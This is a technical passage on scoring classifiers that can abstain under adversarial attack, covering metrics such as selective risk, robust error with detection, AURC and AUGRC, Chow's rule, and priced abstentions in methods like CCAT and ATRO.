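A simple case shows why letting a learner abstain without penalty helps. Suppose the learner has to find an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1, and every input at or above the cut-off is positive. The labels it has seen confine the cut-off to an interval. If the learner must always answer, an attacker can keep choosing inputs inside the remaining interval, where either answer could be wrong. The interval can be divided forever, so the number of mistakes has no limit, even though the VC dimension is only 1.

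Now suppose the learner can abstain and knows how likely an ordinary input is to fall in any part of the range. When an input falls in the gap, the learner picks the answer that, if wrong, would at least halve the gap's probability. Once that probability is below 1/T, it abstains on everything in the gap. Over a million rounds it makes at most 20 mistakes, because 20 halvings bring the probability below one in a million. On average, it abstains on fewer than one ordinary input over those rounds. Neither figure depends on how many inputs the attacker injects.

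Goel and colleagues extend this idea to any set of rules with a finite VC dimension and prove that the total error grows no faster than d² log T. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improve the number of mistakes to the order of d log T. For any β > 0 that the designer chooses, their learner satisfies

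mistakes ≤ d × log(1 + β) / log(4/3)
expected abstentions on ordinary inputs ≤ 2T/β

With d = 10, a million rounds and β = T, this allows at most 480 mistakes and an average of two abstentions on ordinary inputs. Goel and colleagues' learner works through d levels of uncertainty in turn and can make a new series of mistakes at each level. Blanchard and colleagues add the levels into a single measure, and every mistake reduces it by at least a quarter.

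These bounds require the learner to know what ordinary inputs look like. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that a learner without this knowledge can make on the order of √T errors over T rounds, even when d is 1. Their attacker divides the rounds into about √T blocks, each with its own source of inputs. Only one block, chosen at random, is ordinary, and the learner cannot tell which, so each abstention has about a 1/√T chance of counting as an error. The attacker arranges the labels so that answering is about equally risky, and the errors add up to about √T. In a million rounds, that is about 1,000 errors, compared with about 20 for a learner that knows the source.

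Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, showed that learning is still possible without this knowledge for every finite VC dimension if the attacker plans the injections in advance. In the same setting, Blanchard and colleagues found the exact tradeoff between mistakes and abstentions on ordinary inputs. Over T rounds, a learner can keep its mistakes on the order of T^α if it accepts about dT^(1−α) such abstentions, and no learner can do better in general. With d = 1 and a million rounds, a designer can choose roughly 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 abstentions, or 100 mistakes and 10,000 abstentions.

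All these results assume that the labels are correct, including those of injected inputs, which is why researchers call the injections clean-label attacks. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025), a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, corrects some of Goel and colleagues' arguments and extends the approach to noisy labels for rules that consist of a single cut-off. With noise, the learner cannot rule out part of the gap from one label, so it has to decide how much evidence is enough.

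### Who needs the answer

The best argument for excusing abstentions under attack is that nobody is entitled to an answer on an input the attacker made, and that abstaining prevents harm. Both points clearly hold in an example from Blanchard and colleagues. A processor can predict which way a program will branch and start the work early, or it can abstain and wait until the condition is settled. Waiting loses the time a correct prediction would have saved on ordinary programs, but on inputs an attacker has injected to provoke wrong predictions, it leaves the processor no slower than one that never predicts. Content filters are similar. Goldwasser and colleagues describe spammers who distort explicit images to get them past a detector. If the detector abstains and flags the image for inspection, only the spammer loses.

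In both examples the attacker supplies the input. The theory of injected inputs fits them well, because it assumes that the attacker adds inputs and leaves the ordinary ones alone. Tests with a perturbation budget usually represent an attacker who tampers with an input that someone else needs. A driver still needs to know the speed limit after an attacker puts stickers on the sign, and a patient still needs a diagnosis after an attacker alters the scan. Laidlaw and Feizi answer that a diagnostic program can ask for further tests and a car can hand over to its driver. Where the fallback works, that is a good reply about the harm of abstaining, but the patient still has to wait for an answer they were entitled to.

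Even when there is no attacker, excusing abstentions on unfamiliar inputs can hide a classifier's neglect of some groups of people. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method on problems such as guessing gender from photographs of faces. Commercial systems have made far more errors on dark-skinned people in this task, probably because the training photographs showed mostly light-skinned people. A classifier could decline most dark-skinned faces and still do well on their measure, which penalizes abstentions only on inputs that resemble the training data. They recommend collecting more varied training data or, in some cases, not using machine learning.

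### Tiny changes and unmarked inputs

The main objection to robust error with detection is that it ignores the size of the change. Even if the attacker changes a single pixel by one step out of 255, abstaining doesn't count as an error. This is how CCAT, the digit classifier described earlier, gets its good score.

The rule is defensible for natural variation, such as a slightly different camera angle, because the clean test images are themselves new to the classifier. If it abstained on every image slightly different from its training data, it would abstain on the clean test images too, and the formula would penalize that. CCAT abstained on fewer than 2% of clean digits, so it evidently copes with ordinary differences in handwriting. This defense doesn't cover changes that an attacker picks because they cause an abstention. A user whose system stops working after an invisible change has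 a reasonable complaint, but the score doesn't count these abstentions as failures.

The rule also depends on knowing which images are clean, and only the tester knows that. In use, the classifier receives just an image, so a designer cannot tell it to abstain only on altered ones. Any threshold applies to both kinds, which causes the trade-off that Al Makdah and colleagues prove. The operator has the same difficulty afterwards. If a sign reader's coverage drops from 95% to 80% one week, the rule would excuse the extra abstentions if someone had been altering signs but count them as errors if the cause was fog. Heinzler likewise observes that the sequential learner cannot work out its own error, because nobody ever reveals which inputs came from the attacker.

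The rule can still be useful as a guarantee. Blanchard and colleagues' learner abstains on at most two ordinary inputs on average, even though neither the learner nor its operator can tell which ones they are. But that figure depends on knowing what ordinary inputs look like. An operator who has measured coverage on last year's clean photographs has only an estimate of this, which gets worse as cameras age and towns replace their signs.

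## Leaving abstentions out of the count

The lenient rule is hard to apply outside a test because nobody knows which inputs are clean. A third rule avoids this problem by counting abstentions as neither right nor wrong. The tester reports selective risk, the error rate on answered inputs, alongside coverage, the share of inputs answered. An operator who later learns the correct labels can calculate both figures for any week's inputs without knowing which were clean.

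This rule is useful because it separates how accurately a system answers from how often it answers. A person who already has an answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, and the inputs the system declined don't affect that. In the JevAdvBench test described earlier, a customer whose claim the service has just settled would care about the selective risk of 23.5%, while the manager who staffs the fallback would need to know the coverage.

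Selective risk and coverage together give the shares of all inputs answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, but only if both are measured on the same altered inputs. An attacker seeking wrong answers will alter an input differently from one seeking abstentions, so the highest selective risk and the lowest coverage may never occur together.

### The denominator effect

Leaving inputs out changes a percentage even if the classifier stays exactly the same. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, provide a clean example. They used a version of the CIFAR-10 test photographs for which many people had labelled each image, and gave each image a score:

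label uncertainty = 1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any one other label)

The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. Zhang and Evans then measured an existing classifier's accuracy without the 2% of images with the highest scores. Its accuracy on clean images rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, and its robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 rose from 59.5% to 60.4%.

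The test set has 10,000 images. Before the change, the classifier withstood attack on 5,950 of them. Afterwards it withstood attack on about 5,920 of the remaining 9,800, so its robust accuracy rose although it got about 30 fewer images right. If all 200 omitted images had been failures, the result would have been 5,950 ÷ 9,800, or 60.7%. In general,

highest possible accuracy after abstaining = accuracy before ÷ coverage

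At 80% coverage, this classifier could reach 74.4%. At 59.5% coverage it could reach 100%, without a single additional correct answer.

The omitted images were harder than average. About 170 of the 200 were failures under attack, whereas a random 200 would have included about 81. On clean images, the omission removed about 80 mistakes and 120 correct answers.

Treating these abstentions as null events is fair because they depend on human disagreement, which the attacker cannot influence. If people cannot agree on what a photograph shows, it is also doubtful whether any answer should count as right. But no panel of people is available when a classifier is in use. Zhang and Evans tried to use a model's own probabilities to find the doubtful images, but their method picked different images from the ones people found doubtful. Once abstention depends on the classifier's confidence, an attacker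 who can change that confidence can also choose which inputs leave the count.

### Training a classifier to lose confidence

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) developed CCAT, a classifier designed to abstain under attack, and a measure that adapts robust error to it. As previous sections mentioned, CCAT tends to abstain on barely altered digits.

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to classify altered images correctly and with high confidence anywhere within the budget. Stutz and colleagues argue that this behavior does not carry over to larger changes, so attacks often succeed just outside the training budget. CCAT trains the network to become less confident as an image moves away from the original. That pattern can sensibly continue beyond the budget, because low confidence is appropriate for unfamiliar images.

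Each training step uses a batch of images, half of them clean. For each image in the other half, the method searches within the budget for the change δ that gives some wrong class the highest possible confidence. It then works out how much of the original label to keep:

λ = (1 − size of δ ÷ ε)^ρ

The exponent ρ, which Stutz and colleagues set to 10, controls how fast λ falls. The network's target for the altered image is a mixture of the correct label and an even spread over all K classes:

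target = λ × (correct label) + (1 − λ) × (1/K for every class)

Finally, the method adjusts the network to bring its outputs closer to the targets, using the ordinary labels for the clean half.

With ten classes, a change of a tenth of the budget lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to about 41%. At half the budget, the target is about 10%, the same as for every other class. Stutz and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3 for handwritten digits, so a change of only 0.02 lowers the target to about 55%. This largely explains why CCAT abstains on digits that people can still read.

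They also prove that this kind of training can succeed where ordinary adversarial training must fail. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, exactly ε apart, with different correct labels. Ordinary adversarial training pushes the classifier to be confident in both labels at the same points, and the best resulting classifier gets the rarer input wrong. CCAT doesn't require confidence at distance ε, so the classifier can learn both labels.

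After training, Stutz and colleagues use only held-out clean images to set the confidence threshold τ, so that the classifier declines at most 1% of the clean images it classifies correctly. They consider a much higher rate unacceptable.

### A ratio that still counts forced abstentions

Their measure, confidence-thresholded robust error, looks like selective risk under attack:

thresholded robust error = (inputs with an accepted wrong answer somewhere within ε) ÷ (inputs with any accepted answer somewhere within ε)

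If τ is zero, the classifier never abstains and the measure reduces to standard robust error.

An input leaves the count only if the classifier abstains on every version of it within ε. The clean input is one of those versions, at a distance of zero, so if the classifier answers it, the input stays in the denominator whatever the attacker does. If the attacker can then force an abstention but cannot get a wrong answer accepted, the input adds 1 to the denominator and 0 to the numerator. The forced abstention therefore counts as a success, exactly as if the classifier had answered correctly under every attack.

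The sign classifier from the previous section shows the difference. On 100 clean photographs, it gives 90 correct answers and 4 wrong ones and abstains on 6. An attacker can cause accepted wrong answers on 20 of the 90 and on 2 of the 6, and can force abstentions on another 30 of the 90. If the classifier abstains on every version of the other 4 photographs it originally declined, the numerator is 26, the denominator is 96 and the thresholded robust error is 27%.

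Suppose the attacker carries out all these attacks and the tester scores only the answers. The classifier gives 26 wrong answers and 40 right ones, and abstains 34 times. Selective risk is 26 out of 66, or 39%, at 66% coverage. If the count excludes abstentions, an attacker can worsen the classifier's score by making it abstain on inputs it would have got right. Stutz and colleagues' measure is therefore closer to the lenient rule, which excuses abstentions on altered inputs, than to a count of answers alone. It differs from that rule mainly in dropping some inputs that the classifier declines when they are clean.

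The main results under this measure compare a classifier trained with CCAT to one given ordinary adversarial training. Half the training images were clean for both classifiers, and both could abstain, with thresholds set the same way. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Images | Budget | Error, adversarial training | Error, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 (used in training) | 1.7% | 7.4% |
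| MNIST digits | 0.4 | 100.0% | 11.9% |
| SVHN | 0.03 (used in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN | 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 (used in training) | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |

The MNIST results show the intended effect most clearly. When the budget grew from 0.3 to 0.4, attackers could get a confident wrong answer from the adversarially trained network on every digit, but from CCAT on only about one in eight. Within the budget used in training, CCAT did worse than the adversarially trained network on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table cannot show that CCAT avoided errors on the other digits at 0.4 almost entirely by abstaining. Its robust accuracy at that budget is below 1% when abstentions count as errors.

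These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they depend on the attacks of the time. A later attack lowered CCAT's accuracy on answered CIFAR-10 images from about 52% to 34%. One result still supports leaving some abstentions out of the count. Stutz and colleagues started from random noise and searched nearby for images that a network would label confidently. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network accepted all of these images and CCAT accepted none. Noise has no correct label, so it makes no sense to count declining it as a failure.

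### How much a better confidence score could gain

If testers score only the answers given, the result depends heavily on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, measured how much room for improvement there is. They set thresholds at which a classifier declines at most 5% of the images it classifies correctly. (This is not the same as answering 95% of all images, because the classifier may decline any number of those it gets wrong.)

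An adversarially trained network classified 53.58% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly when it had to answer every time. When it could abstain, 57.23% of its answers were correct with a threshold on ordinary confidence, and 88.75% were correct with a threshold on the score it gave to the true class.

The true-class score works so well because a confident wrong answer leaves little probability for the true class. If the network gives a wrong class 0.9, the true class can have at most 0.1, so the answer would pass a test of ordinary confidence but fail a test of the true-class score. Any answer for which the true class scores above one half must be right. No deployed system can use this test, because it requires knowing the right answer. It shows only how much a system could gain by detecting the network's mistakes perfectly.

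Pang and colleagues trained an extra part of the network to estimate the true-class score from the image. Against a stronger attack, this raised accuracy on the images the network answered from 57.30% to 58.21%, so most of the gap remained.

The formula for the denominator effect also gives an upper limit on coverage. Because abstaining cannot create correct answers, coverage can be at most the accuracy before abstaining divided by the accuracy after. The network that scored 88.75% therefore answered at most 60.4% of the attacked images. With ordinary confidence it may have answered as many as 93.6%. In either case it can have given at most 53.58 correct answers per 100 images, though a reader who sees only the two accuracies could easily think it gave many more in the first.

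Against AutoAttack, the standard test used by RobustBench, Pang and colleagues' method classified 48.62% of images correctly without abstention and 84.32% of the images it answered with abstention. The increase is weaker evidence for the method than it seems because, as they note, AutoAttack returns the original clean image whenever it fails to find a harmful change. The right answers therefore come from clean images, on which the network tends to be confident, and most of the wrong ones come from altered images. A real attacker who failed to change the label could still send the altered image, and the network might then be too unsure to answer.

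### Averaging over every threshold

A single threshold can flatter one classifier and hurt another, so some testers average over all of them. They rank the test inputs from the most to the least confident answer, then let the classifier answer only the first input, then the first two, and so on until it answers all N. The area under the risk-coverage curve, AURC, is the average selective risk along the way:

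AURC = average over k = 1 to N of (mistakes among the k most confident answers ÷ k)

In 2024, Traub and colleagues proposed a generalised version, AUGRC, with a different denominator:

AUGRC = average over k = 1 to N of (mistakes among the k most confident answers ÷ N)

AURC divides the number of wrong answers by the number of answers, while AUGRC divides it by the number of inputs, including those the classifier declined. AUGRC is therefore the average share of all inputs that the classifier accepts and gets wrong. Lower is better for both.

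Suppose a classifier's answers to five images, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The selective risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and AURC is their average, 0.197. AUGRC instead divides by 5 throughout, so it averages 0, 0, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, which gives 0.16. If the first and third answers trade places, so that the most confident answer is wrong, AURC more than doubles to 0.497, while AUGRC rises by half to 0.24. AURC rises more because it treats a single wrong answer at the top of the ranking as a 100% error rate. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, prefer AUGRC partly because rare confident mistakes affect it less.

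AUGRC also has a convenient breakdown. Each mistake counts once for every input ranked at or below it, so AUGRC in effect counts pairs made up of a mistake and a less confident answer. Let e be the error rate without abstention, and q the chance that a randomly chosen mistake ranks above a randomly chosen correct answer. For a large test set,

AUGRC = e²/2 + q × e × (1 − e)

The first term depends only on accuracy. The second comes from poor ranking and is zero if every mistake ranks below every correct answer.

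A designer cannot improve either average by making a classifier abstain more, because the tester decides how many inputs the classifier answers at each step. But neither average describes a system as people use it. A sign reader in a car uses one threshold, so its owner does not benefit from good performance at thresholds nobody would choose.

### When robust accuracy and ranking disagree

Sournac and colleagues used these measures to test whether training that improves robust accuracy also makes a classifier better at selecting when to abstain. They compared seven training methods, including their own, on CIFAR-10 and the similar 100-class set CIFAR-100. They used two network sizes and four ways of varying the training images, and trained each combination three times.

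They also compared plain adversarial training with TRADES, which trains a network to be accurate on clean images and to give similar outputs on altered ones. With the larger network on CIFAR-10 and the basic training recipe, TRADES had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (52.92% against 51.63%) but a worse AURC (17.11 against 15.44, both multiplied by 100).

TRADES lost its advantage on AUGRC because it ranked more of its mistakes above correct answers. It scored 12.8, with about 11.1 from its error rate and 1.7 from poor ranking. Plain adversarial training scored 12.3, with about 11.7 from its error rate and 0.6 from poor ranking. TRADES's lower error rate therefore improved its score by about 0.6 relative to plain adversarial training, but its poorer ranking worsened it by about 1.1.

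The full results make this comparison less clear. PGD in the table is a simpler attack than AutoAttack and changes each image in a fixed number of small steps, here 20 or 100. The other recipes include Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, and AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of distortions.

| Recipe and attack | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, TRADES | AURC, plain | AURC, TRADES |
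|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, AutoAttack | 51.63% | 52.92% | 15.44 | 17.11 |
| Cutout, AutoAttack | 52.07% | 53.28% | 15.30 | 16.37 |
| AutoAugment, AutoAttack | 50.68% | 52.76% | 16.91 | 16.83 |
| Basic, PGD with 20 steps | 54.66% | 56.09% | 23.44 | 22.92 |
| Basic, PGD with 100 steps | 54.42% | 55.86% | 23.62 | 23.03 |

With the fourth recipe, AugMix, TRADES was worse on both measures, but its accuracy varied so much between training runs that the average means little. With the smaller network and the basic recipe, the original pattern held under AutoAttack, but under PGD TRADES had better accuracy and slightly better AURC.

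Much of this is probably due to AutoAttack returning clean images. For plain adversarial training, the chance that a correct answer ranked above a mistake was 87% on clean images, 97% under AutoAttack and 78% under PGD. An attack is unlikely to make a network better at ranking its correct answers above its mistakes. Under PGD, where the correct answers also come from altered images, plain adversarial training and TRADES ranked their answers almost equally well. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that robust accuracy and good ranking don't always go together, but it does not establish that TRADES is worse at ranking.

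Sournac and colleagues' own method, EV-AT, trains the network to estimate how much evidence it has for each class and to keep that evidence stable when an attacker alters the image. With the basic recipe on CIFAR-10, EV-AT had the best AURC under AutoAttack, 13.39, although IKL-AT was slightly more accurate, at 56.18% against 55.38%. On CIFAR-100 with the larger network and the same recipe, however, IKL-AT was better under attack on both accuracy and AURC.

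### A good error rate on very few answers

A classifier can keep its selective risk low under attack by declining most inputs. Sournac and colleagues measured what share of attacked images a classifier could answer while keeping its error rate among those answers to 5%. Three strong existing methods could all be reported as 95% accurate under attack, but their coverage was only 26%, 23% and 18%. The first classified about 52% of the attacked images correctly when it answered every time, so it had to withhold more than half of those correct answers to meet the 5% limit.

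CCAT's results on damaged photographs are similarly ambiguous. On CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and other common faults, Stutz and colleagues report an error rate of 8.5% among the answers it gave, slightly higher than its 6.7% on clean images. CCAT may have recognised the damaged photographs or declined the difficult ones, and readers cannot tell which because the main table lists error rates without coverage.

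Low coverage also makes the error rate less certain, because abstentions provide no evidence about how reliable the answers are. If a sign reader answers only 10 of 1,000 attacked photographs and gets all 10 right, its measured selective risk is 0%, but by the usual 95% standard that result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26%.

Reporting coverage beside selective risk exposes these problems, but it does not determine which of two classifiers is better. One may answer 90% of inputs and get 10% of those answers wrong, while the other answers 60% and gets 4% wrong. They have also answered different inputs, and the second may have answered only the easier ones. A tester can make the comparison fairer by adjusting both thresholds until coverage is equal.

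Sournac and colleagues instead state the designer's goal as the lowest selective risk under attack, subject to a minimum coverage under attack. The minimum rules out a classifier that answers almost nothing, but someone has to choose that minimum, and it sharply separates nearly identical systems. If it is 80%, a classifier that answers 79% of inputs fails however accurate it is, while one that answers 81% gets no credit for answering more. A designer who wants every abstention to affect the score has to assign a penalty to each one.

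## Charging a price for each abstention

Once an abstention has a price, a tester can compare a classifier that answers often with one that answers accurately. Suppose that out of 100 inputs, one classifier answers 90 and gets 9 of them wrong, while another answers 60 and gets 2.4 wrong on average. If a mistake costs 1 and an abstention costs c, their totals are

first classifier: 9 + 10c
second classifier: 2.4 + 40c

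The totals are equal when c is 0.22. The second classifier is better when c is lower, and the first is better when c is higher.

### Chow's rule

The price also determines when a classifier should abstain. If its best class is right with probability p, then

expected cost of answering = 1 − p
cost of abstaining = c

Answering has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 1 − p < c, or p > 1 − c. This is Chow's rule, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe as the optimal way to decide which inputs to decline. A designer who knows c can set the confidence threshold τ to 1 − c. The sign reader that gives "60" a score of 0.90 should answer if c is 0.2, because τ is then 0.80, but abstain if c is 0.05, because τ is then 0.95.

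In a two-class problem, the likelier class has a probability of at least one half, so predicting it gives an expected loss of at most one half. Abstaining therefore can't reduce the expected loss if the penalty c is one half or more. With ten classes, the likeliest class may have a probability of only 0.1, so abstaining can reduce the expected loss for any c below 0.9.

For the CIFAR-10 network that Geifman and El-Yaniv tested without an attacker, the best setting changes with the price of an abstention. The table gives the total cost for 1,000 photographs.

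| Setting | Mistakes | Abstentions | Cost if c = 0.1 | Cost if c = 0.3 | Cost if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 65 | 0 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Error limit of 5% | 47 | 40 | 51 | 59 | 67 |
| Error limit of 1% | 7 | 214 | 29 | 72 | 114 |

Each setting is the cheapest at one of the three prices.

### A fixed price under attack

Chow's rule works only if the classifier's confidence is close to the true probability that it is right. A designer can check this on clean inputs, but an attacker looks for inputs where confidence is misleading. The JevAdvBench test of automated decisions used a threshold of 0.8, which is right if a wrong answer costs 1 and sending a decision to a person costs 0.2. Under attack, 41.3% of the decisions went to a person and 13.8% were accepted wrong answers. The average cost was therefore 0.138 + 0.2 × 0.413, or about 0.22, compared with 0.20 for sending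 every decision to a person.

Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, therefore include both the price and the attacker in training. They work mainly with two-class problems and define the loss for an input as

max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of [ 1 for an accepted wrong answer, c for an abstention, 0 for a correct answer ]

Because the loss for an abstention, c, is less than the loss of 1 for an accepted wrong answer, an attacker who wants to do the most damage will force an abstention only where they can't cause an accepted wrong answer. The sign classifier in earlier sections gave 26 accepted wrong answers and 34 abstentions on 100 attacked photographs, so its average loss is 0.26 + 0.34c, or about 0.36 if c is 0.3.

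Kato and colleagues keep c, the penalty for each abstention, above 0 and below one half, so that abstaining always adds some loss but can still be worthwhile. Even within this range, a low penalty can favour a useless classifier when the task is hard. A program that always abstains has a loss of c under any attack. The model at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking in May 2026 had a standard robust error of 26.29%, so at any c below about 0.26 the program that always abstains would have a lower loss.

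ATRO trains two functions together. The sign of f(x) gives the answer, +1 or −1, and the classifier abstains when r(x) is zero or less. The true loss jumps between 0, c and 1, which gives the training procedure no direction in which to improve, so Kato and colleagues replace it with

max( 1 + (a/2) × (r(x) − y f(x)), c × (1 − b r(x)), 0 )

where a and b are positive constants. The first term is large when the classifier accepts an input and f(x) has the wrong sign. The second grows as r(x) falls, which discourages abstention, and it grows faster when c is higher. At each step, training uses the altered input that makes this loss largest. For simple linear models a formula gives the worst case exactly, while for neural networks an attack has to search for it.

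The price strongly affected how often ATRO abstained. On the two-class Diabetes data set, with no attack, it abstained on 74% of inputs at a price of 0.2, 50% at 0.3 and none at 0.4. But pricing abstentions in training did not protect it from a much stronger attacker. Kato and colleagues trained this version against input changes of up to 0.001. Under changes of 0.1, it never abstained at any of the three prices and got 40% of inputs wrong, the same error rate as the methods that could not abstain.

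They also trained networks to tell airplanes from other CIFAR-10 images, at a price of 0.3 per abstention. Under attack with a budget of 4/255, ATRO had an error rate of 11.3%, compared with 26.7% for a network that could abstain but had no adversarial training. ATRO abstained less often (2.6% against 4.2%), so the improvement must have come mainly from adversarial training. But if the test kept the usual one airplane in ten images, ATRO's error rate was higher than the 10% that a program would get under any attack by always answering "not an airplane".

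### Confidence targets for language models

Chow's rule has returned in tests of language models, where the concern is guessing and there is usually no attacker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep giving plausible but false answers partly because most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

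They propose that each question should state a confidence target, t, and how the tester will score the answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's answer is right with probability p, then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above 0 when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t.

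Subtracting each outcome's score from 1 and multiplying the result by 1 − t makes this scoring comparable with Chow's rule. The loss is then 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and 1 − t for "I don't know". So c = 1 − t, and the confidence target is Chow's threshold. With t at 0.75, the original scoring deducts 3 points for a wrong answer (the 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake) and c is 0.25. With t at 0.9, it deducts 9 points and c is 0.1.

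The new element is that the model is told the penalty for a wrong answer before it responds, as students are in exams that announce one, such as the American SAT in the past. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested whether this changes which models look best. Four leading models answered 4,326 factual questions, first normally and then with a safeguard that made them abstain if two attempts disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score, with GPT-5's falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When the questions stated the scoring rule and a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one earned, the safeguard raised all four scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by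 abstaining on every question.

Some tests now penalise an abstention less than a mistake. One is *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge. Its scores run from −100 to 100, with 0 for a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. A mistake therefore loses as much as a correct answer earns, which makes both t and c one half. Artificial Analysis includes the test in version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index, a combined ranking. But the 2026 paper found that most popular benchmarks still graded answers only as right or wrong, and it notes that a 50% target doesn't suit every use.

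### A price that falls as the change grows

A single price treats an abstention on a barely altered image the same as one on an image that the attacker has changed as much as the budget allows. Chen and colleagues argue that the first should cost more. A classifier should be able to cope with a tiny change, whereas a large one may make the correct answer so hard to find that abstaining is the best option left. They therefore let the price depend on r, the distance between the altered input and the clean one, and require that it never rise as r grows. They give two examples:

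step price = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 if r > α₀ε
ramp price = (1 − r/ε)^m

The number α₀, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the budget the full price covers. If α₀ is 0.25, an abstention counts as much as an error when the attacker used up to a quarter of the budget, and has a price of 0 beyond that. The ramp price falls from 1 for a clean input to 0 at the full budget. If m is 1, it falls in a straight line, so the price at half the budget is 0.5. If m is 2, the price at that point is 0.25.

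The total robust loss is the general formula for robust loss with this price filled in:

total robust loss = E[ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of cost(x′) ]

An abstention costs price(d(x, x′)). As before, an accepted wrong answer costs 1 and a correct answer costs 0.

The loss for one input is 1 if there is an accepted wrong answer anywhere in the budget. Otherwise, if the classifier abstains anywhere in the budget, the loss is the price of the nearest abstention, because abstentions farther away never have a higher price. If the classifier answers correctly throughout the budget, the loss is 0.

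### The curve of robust error

Different users will want different prices, and a designer may not know the right one during training. For this reason, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve from which anyone can work out the total robust loss at their own price. For each α from 0 to 1,

s(α) = share of inputs for which some change within αε yields anything but the correct label, or some change within ε yields an accepted wrong answer

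Abstentions within αε count as errors and abstentions farther out do not. Accepted wrong answers count everywhere in the budget.

At α = 1, the first condition covers the whole perturbation budget, so every abstention counts as an error and s(1) is standard robust error. At α = 0, the first condition covers only the clean input, so s(0) is robust error with detection. Between these two values, s(α) never decreases as α increases.

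For the sign classifier, s(0) is 30% and s(1) is 60%. The difference is the 30 photographs with forced abstentions. Suppose that on 10 of them the nearest abstention is at 0.2 of the budget, on another 10 at 0.5 and on the last 10 at 0.8. The curve is then

| α | s(α) |
|---|---|
| From 0 to just below 0.2 | 30% |
| From 0.2 to just below 0.5 | 40% |
| From 0.5 to just below 0.8 | 50% |
| From 0.8 to 1 | 60% |

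With a step price, the total robust loss is the value of the curve at the step, α₀. If α₀ is 0.25, the loss is s(0.25), or 40%. Moving the step can change the loss a great deal, particularly for a classifier such as CCAT that abstains on barely altered digits.

Chen and colleagues' Lemma 1 extends this to any price that starts at 1, never rises and reaches 0 at the edge of the budget:

total robust loss = −∫ s(α) d price(αε), with α running from 0 to 1

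The loss is a weighted average of the curve, with each point weighted by how much the price drops there. The minus sign is there because the price falls. Suppose the price is 1 up to a quarter of the budget, 0.4 from there to 0.6 of the budget and 0 after that. It drops by 0.6 at the first point and by 0.4 at the second, so the loss is 0.6 × s(0.25) + 0.4 × s(0.6), or 44%. Counting the photographs directly gives the same result. The 30 that fail at any price contribute 30, the 10 with an abstention at 0.2 contribute 10, the 10 at 0.5 contribute 4 and the 10 at 0.8 add nothing.

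A linear ramp falls by the same amount everywhere, so every point on the curve has equal weight and the loss is the plain average:

0.2 × 30% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 60% = 45%

Larger values of m give more weight to abstentions near the clean image. In this example the loss is 39% for m = 2 and 35% for m = 4.

Lemma 1 does not cover ATRO's fixed price, because that price doesn't fall to 0. A more general result in the same paper does, but it also requires the share of inputs on which the classifier abstains when they are clean and never gives an accepted wrong answer. The curve counts each of these inputs as a full error, while a fixed price counts it as only c. For the sign classifier the share is 4%, which again gives 0.26 + 0.34c.

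### What the other rules imply about the price

The best reason to set an explicit price is that the other rules already imply one. Counting every abstention as an error sets the price at 1 for all perturbations within the attack budget. Excusing abstentions on altered inputs sets it at 1 for the clean input and 0 for any altered one. Testers who have to state the price must also justify it, and few would choose one that drops from 1 to 0 when a single pixel changes by one intensity level.

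Selective risk also has a meaning in terms of price. It is the price at which using the classifier costs the same as always abstaining. If w is the share of inputs answered wrongly and a the share declined, the two costs are equal when

w + ca = c, which gives c = w/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is selective risk, which was 23.5% under attack in the JevAdvBench test. The automated service was therefore worth using only if sending a decision to a person cost more than 0.235.

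A fixed price between 0 and 1 also rewards a designer for turning dangerous errors into abstentions. If the sign classifier abstained under attack on the 20 photographs where its correct answer now becomes an accepted wrong one, standard robust error would stay at 60%. At a fixed price of 0.3, the average loss would fall from 0.36 to 0.22.

### Disagreement about the price

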